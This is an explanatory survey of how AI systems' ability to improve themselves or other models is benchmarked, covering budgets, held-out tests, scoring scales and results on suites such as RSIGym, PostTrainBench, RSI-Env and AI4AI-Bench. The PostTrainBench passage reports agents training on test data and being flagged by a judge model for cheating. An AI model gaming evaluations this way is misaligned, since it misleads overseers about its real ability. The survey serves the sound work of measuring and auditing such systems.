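# Comparing self-improvement fairly between general AI models and specialised AI systems

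## What is being compared, and why a fair comparison is hard

In AI research, self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's work improves its own performance or that of a system it is developing. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about a machine that could design better machines than people can, but until recently there was little to measure. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) searched for preprints on "recursive self-improvement", meaning self-improvement in which gains help to produce further gains. They found 173 by mid-October 2026, 153 of them from that year.

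Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and leaderboards, which rank AI systems by score, appeared alongside the papers. The system at the top of a leaderboard is not necessarily the best self-improver, because the systems may have cost very different amounts, and some had years of preparation for that kind of task while others had none. The people who run these tests disagree on how to account for these differences.

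### General models and specialised systems

A general frontier model is a leading model that its maker sells for any use and did not build for the test at hand. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, had the highest score of 13 such models on RSI Bench, a set of 45 AI research tasks that Yi and Gosai presented for the company Scale AI in *Introducing RSI Bench* (2026). A specialised system is a model, or a program around a model, built or trained for one class of task. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, is a clear example.

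Newer specialised systems often contain a general model, which blurs the distinction between the two. One example is AIDE², which Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built at the company Weco AI and describe in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Its core program receives some code and a number to improve. It drafts changes, runs them, repairs the ones that crash and builds on the best. The harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions, runs this process. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model from Google, writes the new code.

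AIDE² also has an outer loop that rewrites the harness. Over eight days, that loop made seven successive improvements, and the program's average grade on a set of AI research tasks rose from 0.703 to 0.778 while the underlying model stayed the same. This result can be accurately described both as a specialised system getting better and as a general model getting better software.

General models also run inside added software in these tests. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them as AI researchers, running the Claude and DeepSeek models in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex, both of which are harnesses for programming work. "General" and "specialised" are two ends of a scale, so it is usually more useful to ask which parts of a system someone prepared for the test and what that preparation required.

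### Researcher, target and test

RSIGym also separates two roles. The research agent is the AI system that designs and runs the experiments, and the target system is the model and harness it tries to improve. In the main runs, the target was a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, with a minimal harness, and the research agent could change the training data, the training settings and the harness code. With Claude Opus 5 as the research agent, the target's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of faults in real software, rose from 17.67% to 50.33%, but Claude Opus 5 itself did not improve.

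So the term "self-improvement" is often used loosely, for cases where the system doing the research is not the one being improved. Meng and colleagues did test one case where they were the same, by having the model Qwen3.8-27B conduct research on itself. It compared several versions of itself on six tasks and picked the best, which scored 0.7500 on those tasks, against 0.5816 for the original. On the full set of 37 tasks, the chosen version scored 0.5626, slightly below the original's 0.5666.

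A system that has picked its best version on six tasks has partly picked the version that got lucky on those six. This is the usual argument for held-out tasks, which nobody has used to choose a change, a setting or a checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training). *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the system also stops updating itself before the held-out tasks begin.

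Published scores differ in whether they come from held-out tests. Yi and Gosai grade each RSI Bench submission on a hidden test. Meng and colleagues state that the main RSIGym scores are not held-out, because the research agents could evaluate their candidates on the same benchmark tasks while they worked. AIDE² has both kinds of score. Its rise to 0.778 is on the grade used to select the rewrites, but the final agent also beat the starting agent on all four outside benchmarks, which played no part in selection.

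### Three things called self-improvement

Suppose an AI system is playing an unfamiliar game. After a few losses, it works out that red tiles are fatal and stops stepping on them. This is self-improvement within a task, and it may vanish when the game ends. Now suppose the system writes "avoid red tiles" in a file that it reads before every later game. If the note helps, this is retained improvement. Finally, suppose the system rewrites its note-taking routine so that its future notes are more useful. This is improvement of the improver, the procedure that proposes changes.

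Chen and colleagues make the same distinctions between changes to a single answer, changes to stored state and changes to the improver. They add changes to the evaluator, which are better treated as a reason to distrust a rising score than as an improvement. They also warn that changing stored state or the improver does not guarantee a benefit, because a system can keep a useless note and an improver that can edit itself may make itself worse.

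Evidence supports the warning about useless notes. *RecurSciBench* (2026) compared 24 self-improved versions of AI research systems with their starting versions on 20 test tasks in data-driven science. Half of the 24 did worse overall, the changes ranged from −3.34% to +2.62%, and every version did worse on at least 8 of the 20 tasks. Because a system can easily keep a change that doesn't help, one has to measure whether the change helps on the next task.

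A puzzle leaderboard such as ARC-AGI-3, where the player must discover the rules of small games without instructions, measures improvement within a task. A system is scored on what it works out during the game, not on anything it retains afterwards. An AI research benchmark such as RSI Bench or RSIGym measures retained improvement, normally in the target system. The research agent submits a trained model or a piece of code for grading. Neither kind of test measures improvement of the improver. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this about their own environment, where nobody has yet tested whether the improved systems make later research cycles go better.

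Most people who worry or hope that AI progress will feed on itself are thinking of systems that get better at making improvements. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between "weak" self-improvement, which tunes performance within a fixed method and has diminishing returns, and "strong" self-improvement, which increases the capacity to improve. According to the paper, no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind.

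Sceptics often point to this gap. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, objected in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that programs have refined their own performance for decades, and that it is far harder to build a system that can do the research behind a more powerful successor. He is right about the history, but his objection does not apply to the claims that current leaderboards provide evidence about, which are that a system adapts well within a task or can improve a small model on a budget.

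### What a system can spend

Two systems that take the same test can differ in at least seven resources.

- Pre-training compute is the computing power that went into the general model before the test.
- Task-specific training is further training, or an automated search for a better harness, on tasks like those in the test.
- The agent's own tokens are the word fragments that the research agent reads and writes while it works. Providers charge for them.
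- Experiment compute is the processor time for training and running the candidates that the agent tries.
- Wall-clock time is the number of hours from start to finish, however many machines run at once.
- Scored attempts are the occasions on which the system may see a score before it submits its final answer.
- Human preparation is the work that people put into building, tuning and repairing the system.

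A "fixed budget" rarely covers all seven. Srikanth and colleagues set a dollar budget for each task that covers both the agent's own tokens and the cost of running its solutions. Meng and colleagues allow $500 for each benchmark run, but this pays only for experiments, and the research agent's own tokens are billed separately. A result "at $500" would therefore reflect different spending in the two set-ups.

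Leaving out the tokens used for self-improvement can change which method looks more efficient. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) compares several self-improvement methods on the same 89 computer-terminal tasks, counting the tokens each method used to improve itself as well as those it used on the tasks. A method called Meta-Harness, which searches for better control code, used 578 million tokens on its search and 184 million on the tasks. A much simpler method, which keeps one short note and revises it after failures, used less than half a million tokens on the note and 214 million on the tasks. Meta-Harness therefore used fewer tokens on the tasks but more than three times as many in total, and it solved one task fewer than the simpler method.

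Pre-training compute poses another problem because it is used before the test begins, so no test organiser can limit it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem when it studied Anthropic in 2026. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found the capabilities of Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but warned that the figure was uncertain. Before it could attribute any of the acceleration to AI, it had to rule out the possibility that Anthropic had begun to scale up its training compute faster.

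A self-improvement loop can record rising scores without any real improvement. Chen and colleagues model a loop that tries changes with no effect and keeps any that score higher than the current best. If the scores contain independent random error, a loop that tries 99 such changes will accept 4.2 of them on average, and its recorded score will rise with each one it accepts. Real loops break the model's assumptions, and Chen and colleagues offer it only as a reference point. The main AIDE² run also tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, while two further runs accepted two and four. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the case for AIDE² has to rest on the outside benchmarks.

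Human preparation is the hardest of the seven to quantify. Weco's engineers spent two years developing the agent that AIDE² had to beat. People may also keep working during the run. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics project in which humans repaired the harness about twice for every skill change the system accepted.

### An invented case

Two research agents, A and B, each try to raise the score of the same small model, which starts at 20 out of 100. A runs many experiments at once, spending $60 an hour and gaining 6 points an hour. B runs one carefully chosen experiment at a time, spending $10 an hour and gaining 2 points an hour. For simplicity, assume these rates stay constant.

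| Limit | A's final score | B's final score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours, any cost | 50 | 30 |
| $120, any length of time | 32 | 44 |
| 5 hours and $120 | 32 | 30 |

Under the time limit, A wins easily. Under the money limit, B wins because it can work for twelve hours, while A has to stop after two. With both limits in force, A still stops after two hours, but B runs out of time with $70 unspent, so A is slightly ahead. All three results are valid, but the winner depends on which limits the organiser chooses, because A gains more per hour and B gains more per dollar.

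Preparation costs also affect the comparison. Suppose B's makers spent $6,000 beforehand fitting it to this kind of task. Gaining 24 points costs $240 with A and $120 with B, so B saves $120 per use and its makers recover the $6,000 after 50 uses. For someone with only three models to improve, A is cheaper once preparation is counted, even though B wins the test under a money limit.

Real results can show the same pattern. In RSIGym, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash closed on average 43% of the gap between the target's starting score and a perfect one, and GPT-6 Astra closed 41%. DeepSeek's five runs cost $1,096 and took 39 hours in total, while Astra's cost $1,343 and took 19 hours. These results do not establish that Astra would win under a time limit, because each figure comes from single runs, Astra stopped on its own, and Meng and colleagues do not report where DeepSeek stood after 19 hours. *Who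 Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes the same tension in a robotics project, ENPIRE, where records of robot use, processor use and tokens showed a trade-off between improving quickly and using resources efficiently.

### Rival views of fairness

The most familiar view is that every system should get the same budget and the higher score wins. Others reply that any single budget favours some system, and would compare how each system's score changes with its budget. A different camp cares most about the model itself, and wants each model tested through one common interface without its maker's software, so that the software can't raise the score. Their opponents answer that nobody uses a model without such software, and that a fair comparison should test each system as its maker would run it.

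In all of these cases, the improver must be tested as well as its product. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) explains that a successor can score higher because it has accumulated experience or started from a stronger system, even though the mechanism that improves it is no better than before. Chen and colleagues therefore separate product claims, which are about the final system, from process claims, which are about how improvements are produced. They require a swap test for any claim that the improver itself has got better, in which the earlier and later improvers each work on the same starting system with the same budget.

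## The benchmarks in common use

Most benchmarks in this field test product claims. They differ mainly in which parts of the starting system the research agent may change, so sorting them that way makes sense.

The narrowest benchmark, *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), lets the agent write a model's training examples and choose a few permitted settings, but keeps the rest of the training process fixed. In AI4AI-Bench, the agent designs the training algorithm. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) allows almost any method of changing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. In AutoHarnessBench, the weights stay fixed and the agent rewrites the harness. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent change both the model and the harness. The *Vals RSI Index* (Vals AI, 2026) averages scores on four tasks, each of which lets the agent change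 something different.

| Benchmark | What the agent may change | Starting point | Budget | Score | Check on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSIBench-Data | Training data and a few settings | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | 16 hours and $500 | Target's score on one benchmark | Agent picks its final version before it sees official results |
| Vals, language-model training | Training program | Program that trains a small GPT model | 24 hours on one H100 processor | Error in predicting text | Hidden test text |
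| PostTrainBench | Weights, by almost any method | Four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters | 10 hours on one H100 | Weighted average over seven benchmarks | No training on test questions, but agents can score candidates as they go |
| Vals, post-training | Weights and generation settings | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 30 hours on 16 processors, plus $100 of calls to other models | Accuracy on finance tasks | 126 held-out tasks |
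| Vals, harness engineering | Harness | Judging program around Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 12 hours | Agreement with reference grades | 24 held-out apps |
| Vals, compression | Compression program | 100 MB of Wikipedia text | 24 hours on one H100 | Compressed size | None, since the agent sees the text it must compress |
| RSI-Env | Model and harness | Qwen3.8-27B with a minimal harness | Ten rounds of 3 hours | Scores on four standard benchmarks | Agent sees no benchmark scores in two of three settings |

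### Model weights

The first benchmarks for AI research agents used ordinary machine-learning work. MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. OpenAI's o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them. Later systems with more advanced harnesses have won medals in up to 47%, according to Rank and colleagues. MLGym, released in 2025, put a mixture of research tasks into containers with a common interface. Both benchmarks are now mostly of historical interest. A model that predicts house prices has little in common with the agent that built it, so a Kaggle medal is weak evidence that the agent could improve a language model.

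PostTrainBench tests that ability directly by having an agent post-train a small language model. Post-training turns a base model, which can continue a text but has not learned to follow instructions, into a useful assistant. The agent receives one of four base models and has ten hours on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, to raise the model's score on one of seven benchmarks. It has internet access but receives no starter code, training data or recommended settings.

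Rank and colleagues published the record of one run in which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to train Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions for the HumanEval benchmark. The agent gathered about 203,000 training examples and started a training run that needed far more time than was available. When that training run timed out, with under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again and repaired a missing configuration file. The model, which had started at zero, then scored 28.7%, and a final training run on 30,000 examples raised its score to 37.3%. The agent's tokens cost $4.62.

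This record also shows that PostTrainBench is not strictly held-out. Agents may not train on the test questions, but this one scored its candidates on 150 of HumanEval's 164 problems and used the results to decide what to try next. It was therefore choosing between candidates on nearly the same questions as the final test. In their comparison of benchmark rules, Meng and colleagues mark PostTrainBench as not enforcing a separation between training and evaluation data.

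In the March 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 led with a weighted average of 23.2%. The untrained base models scored 7.5%, and the makers' official post-trained versions scored 51.1%. The best agent in the conference version of *PostTrainBench* reached 27.9%. More recent agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol raised that model's score from 4.52% to 36.48%, about four fifths of the way to the official version's 44.81%, although a score on one base model is not comparable with an average over four.

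The early part of that distance is probably easier to cover than the rest. Base models often fail because they write answers in the wrong format, and Rank and colleagues expect that teaching them to follow instructions and format answers would be enough to reach about 30%. One of their baselines supports this. The average rose from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training when they dropped the chat format and showed the base models a few worked examples. Only five of the 22 agent set-ups in their March table scored higher.

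Results also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On function calling, where the model must write a correctly formatted request to a software tool, GPT-5.6 Sol brought Qwen3-4B to 93.5%, above the official version's 84%. On creative writing, it brought the model to 13.57%, compared with 49.2% for the official version. Agents seem to do best on narrow tasks where the format of the answer matters most.

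Rank and colleagues found similar cases in March. In the best known, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. The researchers caution that Google used far more computing power and built its model for general use, while the agent only had to optimise for a single test.

The 89% also depends on whether the run followed PostTrainBench's rules, which forbid training on test data, altering the evaluation code and substituting another model. A language model judges this by reading each run's code and data, and a run that it flags receives the base model's score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly broke the rule on test data in function calling, apparently because the public dataset labels the test questions as training data. The judge cleared the run that scored 89%, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss violations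 as well as flag runs that broke no rule.

Rule-breaking occurred among strong agents as well as weak ones. Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked first, received 12 flags in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked second, received none. Without a judge, cheating would have improved some agents' leaderboard scores.

A PostTrainBench score also depends on the harness, the software around the agent. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7% in an open-source one. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several harnesses that other developers have since built specifically for this kind of task. DataMaster organises its attempts at building a dataset in a tree and keeps a memory of what worked, while AutoTrainess splits the job into explicit steps for planning, data, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo instead generates practice tasks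 in post-training, so that the skill can be trained into the agent's weights. Such systems are well towards the specialised end of the scale by the time they reach the leaderboard.

### Training data

An agent can fail at PostTrainBench because it had a poor idea or because it never got its training code to run, and the score doesn't show which. RSIBench-Data prevents most of the code failures by running the training on a shared service. The agent studies the target model's failures and writes training examples, and the service trains the model on them with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The agent gets back a score and transcripts of the model's attempts, and it can revise its data and try again until it runs out of time or money.

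Several rules keep the comparison fair. The agent may not put evaluation tasks or their answers into the training data. If it uses another model to write worked solutions, that model must be Claude Opus 4.8, so that no agent benefits from a better teacher. The agent must also commit to one version before seeing the official result.

Meng and colleagues ran four agents on each of six benchmarks, for a total of 24 searches. No agent was best on all six. GPT-5.6 Sol led on the three benchmarks for terminal use, science and mathematics, while a different agent won each of the three software repair benchmarks.

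Their main finding is that agents make useful discoveries but do not reliably learn from feedback. In 14 of the 24 searches (58.33%), the agent improved on its first valid attempt. This is weaker evidence of learning than it sounds, because if an agent made three attempts of equal merit and luck alone decided the scores, there would be a two-in-three chance that a later attempt beat the first.

The other half of the finding is that, among searches that continued after their best score, 78.26% ended on a worse attempt and the rest only matched the best. No later attempt can beat the best score, so part of this is true by definition. It is more informative that 23 of the 24 searches continued past their best, which follows from the percentage working out at 18 of 23. If agents were learning steadily, we would expect more of them to finish on their best attempt. But an agent that searches until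 it stops improving would produce the same pattern, so it's hard to conclude much about learning from these two percentages alone. They do show that an agent needs to save its best version.

Some evidence also suggests that an agent can do little to improve a model by changing only its training data. In a track of RSIGym where Claude Opus 5 was limited to such changes, the target model succeeded 6 more times in 300 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and 5 fewer times in 267 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer-terminal tasks. Meng and colleagues suggest that a fixed training recipe leaves little room to do more than reproduce what the base model already does.

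### The harness

AutoHarnessBench, which Sleiman and colleagues released in 2026, keeps the model's weights fixed and has the agent search for a better harness. According to Meng and colleagues, the agent receives public feedback during the search, and the result is then scored on a held-out evaluation.

Changing the harness can greatly affect benchmark scores. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a way to improve a harness while the model's weights stay fixed, and reports separate scores for the tasks that guided the changes and for held-out tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the held-out score rose from 40.5% to 61.9% for MiniMax M2.5 and from 42.9% to 57.1% for GLM-5. On SWE-bench Verified, the gains ranged from 1.5 points for GLM-5 to 21.2 points for a small Qwen model. In most cases, scores on held-out tasks rose by roughly as much as scores on the tasks that guided the changes, or by more, so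 the new harnesses were not simply overfitted to particular tasks.

They may still have fitted themselves to the benchmark. *Bad Genius* (2026) distinguishes shortcuts that work on particular tasks from shortcuts that work on a whole benchmark. For example, if a benchmark's faulty file is always in the same folder, a harness that tells the model to look there first will do better on every task, including the held-out ones, but won't help on other software. Held-out tasks do not expose such shortcuts because they share the benchmark's file names, folder layout and style of feedback.

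*Bad Genius* addresses shortcuts by keeping the tasks and answers the same, changing how the benchmark presents them, and counting only the gain that remains. Testing on a different benchmark would catch many of the same shortcuts, which is why the four outside benchmarks were such useful evidence for AIDE². A held-out split within one benchmark is a weaker check than people often assume.

### Model and harness together

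RSI-Env comes closest to self-improvement in the everyday sense. It starts with Qwen3.8-27B in a minimal harness. In the "Self" condition, this system has ten three-hour rounds to train its own weights, rewrite its own harness, or both. Each accepted version carries out the next round. In the "Teacher" condition, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra makes the changes instead. A controller that the agent cannot edit holds the test data and accepts any new version that runs, whether or not it is better.

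Qu and colleagues also vary how much the agent knows about its goal. It may have a named benchmark with feedback, a broad goal such as "reasoning", or no stated goal. In the last two cases, the agent never sees a benchmark score, so the final tests are properly held-out. They cover graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2026), terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). These are the percentages for the Self condition:

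| Goal | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| None stated | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Using tools | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |

When given a broad goal, the system always improved on a benchmark that matched it. In the knowledge run, its SimpleQA score rose to 85% and then to 88% over successive versions. But every run also made the system worse at something, which a benchmark that reported only the targeted score would not have shown. In the knowledge run, its GPQA Diamond score fell by 12 points.

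Some of the gains amount to only one or two problems. AIME has 30 problems, so a rise from 53.3% to 56.7% is one more problem solved. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, and the rise to 14.6% is two more tasks. The run aimed at tool use gained the most on AIME, while the run aimed at reasoning gained nothing there, which suggests that chance strongly affects individual figures.

The larger models were not reliably better at improving the target. With no stated goal, GPT-5.6 Sol left the target worse on all four benchmarks. However, it used only 1.27 of its 30 hours, against 28.95 hours for the small model that worked on itself. The small model may have done better because it was more capable at research, but it is at least as likely that it did better because it kept working for longer.

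### Four kinds of research in one index

Vals AI has tested 27 models on its four tasks, each in an off-the-shelf harness. On every task, a score of 0 is the starting baseline, 0.5 is a reference result from a publication, people or a frontier model, and 1 is the theoretical best. In the version of 15 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the highest averages, at about 0.38 and 0.37. Results differ greatly between the four tasks, which the averages don't show.

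Post-training was by far the hardest. Before any changes, the target scored 35.38% on the finance tasks. Only seven of the 27 models raised that score, two matched it exactly, and 18 lowered it. GPT-5.5 spent $2,411 and lowered the score to 1.5%.

Opus 5 did well here because it found that the target model was leaving out a required argument in about 84% of its early search requests. It wrote training examples for that error, and the final score rose to 42.2%. Claude Fable 5.1 trained two add-ons, rejected both, and submitted the original weights with better instructions for finance questions. This was a sensible decision, and it scored 39.99%, the fourth-best result. But the task was a post-training one, so a benchmark's name does not always describe how its top scorers got their results.

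In language-model training, Fable 5.2 beat a published human result. Its program reached 0.8232 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, against 0.85 in a 2019 paper. Vals AI warns that the comparison does not reproduce the original conditions. The agents' programs train for 30 minutes on one H100, whereas the 2019 model took 175 hours on an older processor. The agents could also use techniques published since 2019, and the strongest entries mostly combined and tuned these. Running more experiments did not guarantee a better result. GPT-5.6 Sol ran 114 trials and finished behind most of the others, while Fable 5.1 ran 47 and came fourth.

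On compression, the best entry fell just short of the reference. On harness engineering, all the models scored well below the 93.6% agreement between two human graders. GPT-6 Sol came first with 81.46% and Fable 5.1 second with 81.30%. The test consists of 205 judgements, each made three times, so the gap between them was one judgement out of 615.

Qwen 3.8 Max found during its run that identical harnesses could receive different scores, and started testing unchanged copies alongside its new versions. Its final harness scored 73.17%, 74.63% and 70.73% in three evaluations, a spread wider than the gap between first and eighth place in the ranking. The ranking averages three evaluations, which reduces this noise, but it doesn't reduce the effect of luck in the research itself, because each model attempted each task only once.

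### The tests underneath

Apart from some of the Vals tasks, these suites use ordinary benchmarks to measure how good a system is after the agent has improved it. RSIGym and RSIBench-Data both use SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, AIME and GPQA Diamond, and RSI-Env uses three of the same families. Any flaw in those benchmarks also affects the self-improvement score.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems and uses automated tests to check whether a proposed repair works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. It concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. In September, the research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

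The faulty tests affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. They distort any score that measures progress towards 100%. In RSIGym, for example, Opus 5's gain on this benchmark closed 40% of the gap to a perfect score. If 16% of the problems were impossible to pass, the same gain would close 49% of the gap to the highest achievable score. The faulty tests probably have little effect on the ranking of agents, since all agents face the same ones.

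Leaked test problems are a bigger threat to the ranking. An agent that remembers a test problem can pass it on to the target through the training examples it writes, perhaps without copying it word for word. Some agents will remember more than others. Meng and colleagues check for leaks in RSIGym by searching the training data for sequences of 13 words or word fragments that also appear in the test, which catches copying but could easily miss a paraphrase. Rank and colleagues found an indirect leak, in which the agent had used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the test.

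### The laboratories' own series

Two laboratories also publish measures of how much of their own research is done by AI. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic put this share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, and notes that it used its own models for the ratings.

OpenAI set itself the milestone of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the milestone by its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention.

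These measures cover real research, an advantage over a ten-hour exercise with a small model. But they cannot rank Claude against OpenAI's systems, because one is a share of a company's work and the other is a threshold, and each laboratory defined its own measure, supplied the tasks and did the measuring. Even within one company, the share of work led by AI could change because the mix of research projects changed, even if the AI stayed the same.

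## Scoring tasks of different difficulty on one scale

Suppose research agent A raises one system's benchmark score from 90% to 95%, and research agent B raises another system's from 10% to 40%. There are at least three reasonable ways to compare these gains, and the winner depends on the method.

| Scale | A: 90% to 95% | B: 10% to 40% | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5 | 30 | B |
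| Log-odds | 0.75 | 1.79 | B |
| Gap closed | 0.50 | 0.33 | A |

Gap closed is the gain divided by the distance from the starting score to the maximum:

gap closed = (final score − starting score) ÷ (maximum score − starting score)

A removed half of its system's remaining errors (5 ÷ 10), while B removed a third (30 ÷ 90).

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A raised the odds from 9 to 19, roughly doubling them, while B raised them from 1/9 to 2/3, multiplying them by six. The gain in log-odds is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds rose. The usual reason for using log-odds is a simple model of testing, in which each system has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the log-odds of success equal the ability minus the difficulty. If the model is right, a gain in log-odds measures the gain in ability, however hard the tasks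 were.

The best scale depends on the purpose of the comparison. If every solved task is worth the same amount of money, percentage points are the right measure. If a person has to find and fix each failure, A has halved that person's work, and gap closed is more informative. Log-odds are mainly useful for estimating ability from tests of different difficulty.

### Gap closed in practice

RSIGym scores each of its five benchmarks by gap closed, which is the gain in score divided by the gap between the starting score and 100%. With Claude Opus 5 as the research agent, the target's score on AIME, the mathematics benchmark, rose from 31.67% to 97.78%, closing 66.11 ÷ 68.33 = 0.97 of the gap. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 17.67% to 50.33%, closing 32.66 ÷ 82.33 = 0.40 of the gap. Meng and colleagues average the five results for each agent and rank the agents by the average.

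The six agents finish in the same order whether one averages percentage points or log-odds. They all started from the same target system, so every sensible scale gives the same order on any single benchmark, and only averaging across benchmarks could have changed it. The choice of scale matters much more when the starting scores differ, such as when comparing a general model's first attempt at a task with further gains by a specialised system that was already good at it.

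Gap closed works badly if the maximum score is unreachable, as it is on SWE-bench Verified because of the faulty tests. It also penalises the same drop much more heavily when the starting score is high. A fall from 90% to 80% counts as −1, while a fall from 40% to 30% counts as −0.17, so a single drop on an easy benchmark can cancel large gains on several hard ones.

Log-odds have the opposite weakness of exaggerating small differences near the top. The AIME result was 176 correct answers in 180 attempts. Two more correct answers would have added 0.70 to the log-odds, almost as much as A's whole gain in the example, but only 0.02 to the gap closed. A perfect score would make the log-odds infinite.

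### AI4AI-Bench

Scores are harder to combine when they don't share a unit, as percentages do. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines ten tasks that each use a different measure, including the share of programming problems solved, an aesthetic score for generated images and the error of a model that predicts text.

Each task is a frozen research repository, a fixed copy of a project's code and starting model. The ten repositories cover ten kinds of training algorithm, such as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning in a game, and pruning, which removes weights from a finished model. The research agent has four hours on one B300, an Nvidia data-centre processor, to improve the algorithm. It may test its ideas any number of times on a proxy that takes less compute than the final measure.

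The agent must stop after four hours, and the organisers take only its source code. They run that code from the beginning for up to twelve hours, score the last three checkpoints and keep the best. They run the repository's original code in the same way. The agent never has access to the final measure, although on some tasks the stand-in measure uses part of the same data. On one task, the agent can see 512 of the 2,985 pairs of answers in the final test.

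To put the results on one scale, Chi and colleagues fix three points for each task. A model with no information about the task scores 0, the algorithm that came with the repository scores 0.1, and the best possible value of the measure scores 1. Above 0.1, the formula is:

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × gap closed

For example, the original algorithm in the preference-optimisation task, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, reached 42.4% on an instruction-following test. A submission from Opus 5 reached 62.2%. It closed 0.34 of the gap and scored 0.41.

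The formula still leaves a choice of units. The pruning task measures perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between when predicting the next one. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. One submission lowered perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2, which closes 71% of the gap to a perfect score, but only 30% if perplexity is first converted to its logarithm. Chi and colleagues use the logarithm because it makes perplexity comparable with their other measures of prediction error.

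The choice between raw perplexity and its logarithm can change which task an agent seems to be better at. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its second-highest reasoning effort, closed 46% of the gap on the game task. On the pruning task, it closed 75% of the gap in raw perplexity but 34% in log perplexity.

Chi and colleagues tested six systems in 29 configurations, each combining a model, a harness and a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks. The mean score was 0.166, which corresponds to closing roughly 7% of the gap. The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, averaged 0.250, which corresponds to roughly 17%. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent did worse than the algorithm it started with.

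The scores are low partly because the scale ends at a perplexity of 1, which would require a model to predict every word of the test text with certainty. No model can do that, so the mean of 0.166 does not show that agents found only 7% of the available improvement.

The type of change the agents made is more informative. Chi and colleagues had a language model classify the 263 submissions with an identifiable change. In 141 of them, the agent changed only how the training run was carried out, for example by training for longer or adjusting the learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example by rewriting the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce. Submissions that changed how the model learns scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. However, stronger systems made such changes more often, so the difference can't be attributed entirely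 to the changes.

Raising reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share of submissions that changed how the model learns, from 8% to 64%, and the mean score, from 0.094 to 0.196. Part of the difference in scores comes from failures at the lowest setting, where six of the 30 attempts produced no usable model and scored 0. If those six agents had left the code unchanged, the mean at that setting would have been about 0.114.

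A single task also accounts for much of the rise. In the game task, a model learns to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. With the original reinforcement-learning algorithm, the model solved 17% of the test puzzles. Some agents generated puzzles, labelled each step with the best move and trained the model to imitate those moves. The model then solved every test puzzle, for a score of 1. No submission to any other task scored above 0.714. Among the GPT models, which all ran in the same harness, the Sokoban task contributed more than half of the gain from lowest to highest effort.

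Sokoban also affects the ranking. At their highest effort settings, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.245 and Kimi K3 0.174, but without Sokoban, Kimi K3 would lead by 0.180 to 0.162. It is also doubtful that the winning method is the kind of discovery the benchmark was built to find. Chi and colleagues focus on training algorithms because every later training run can benefit from a better one, but imitating perfect moves only helps where someone can already compute them.

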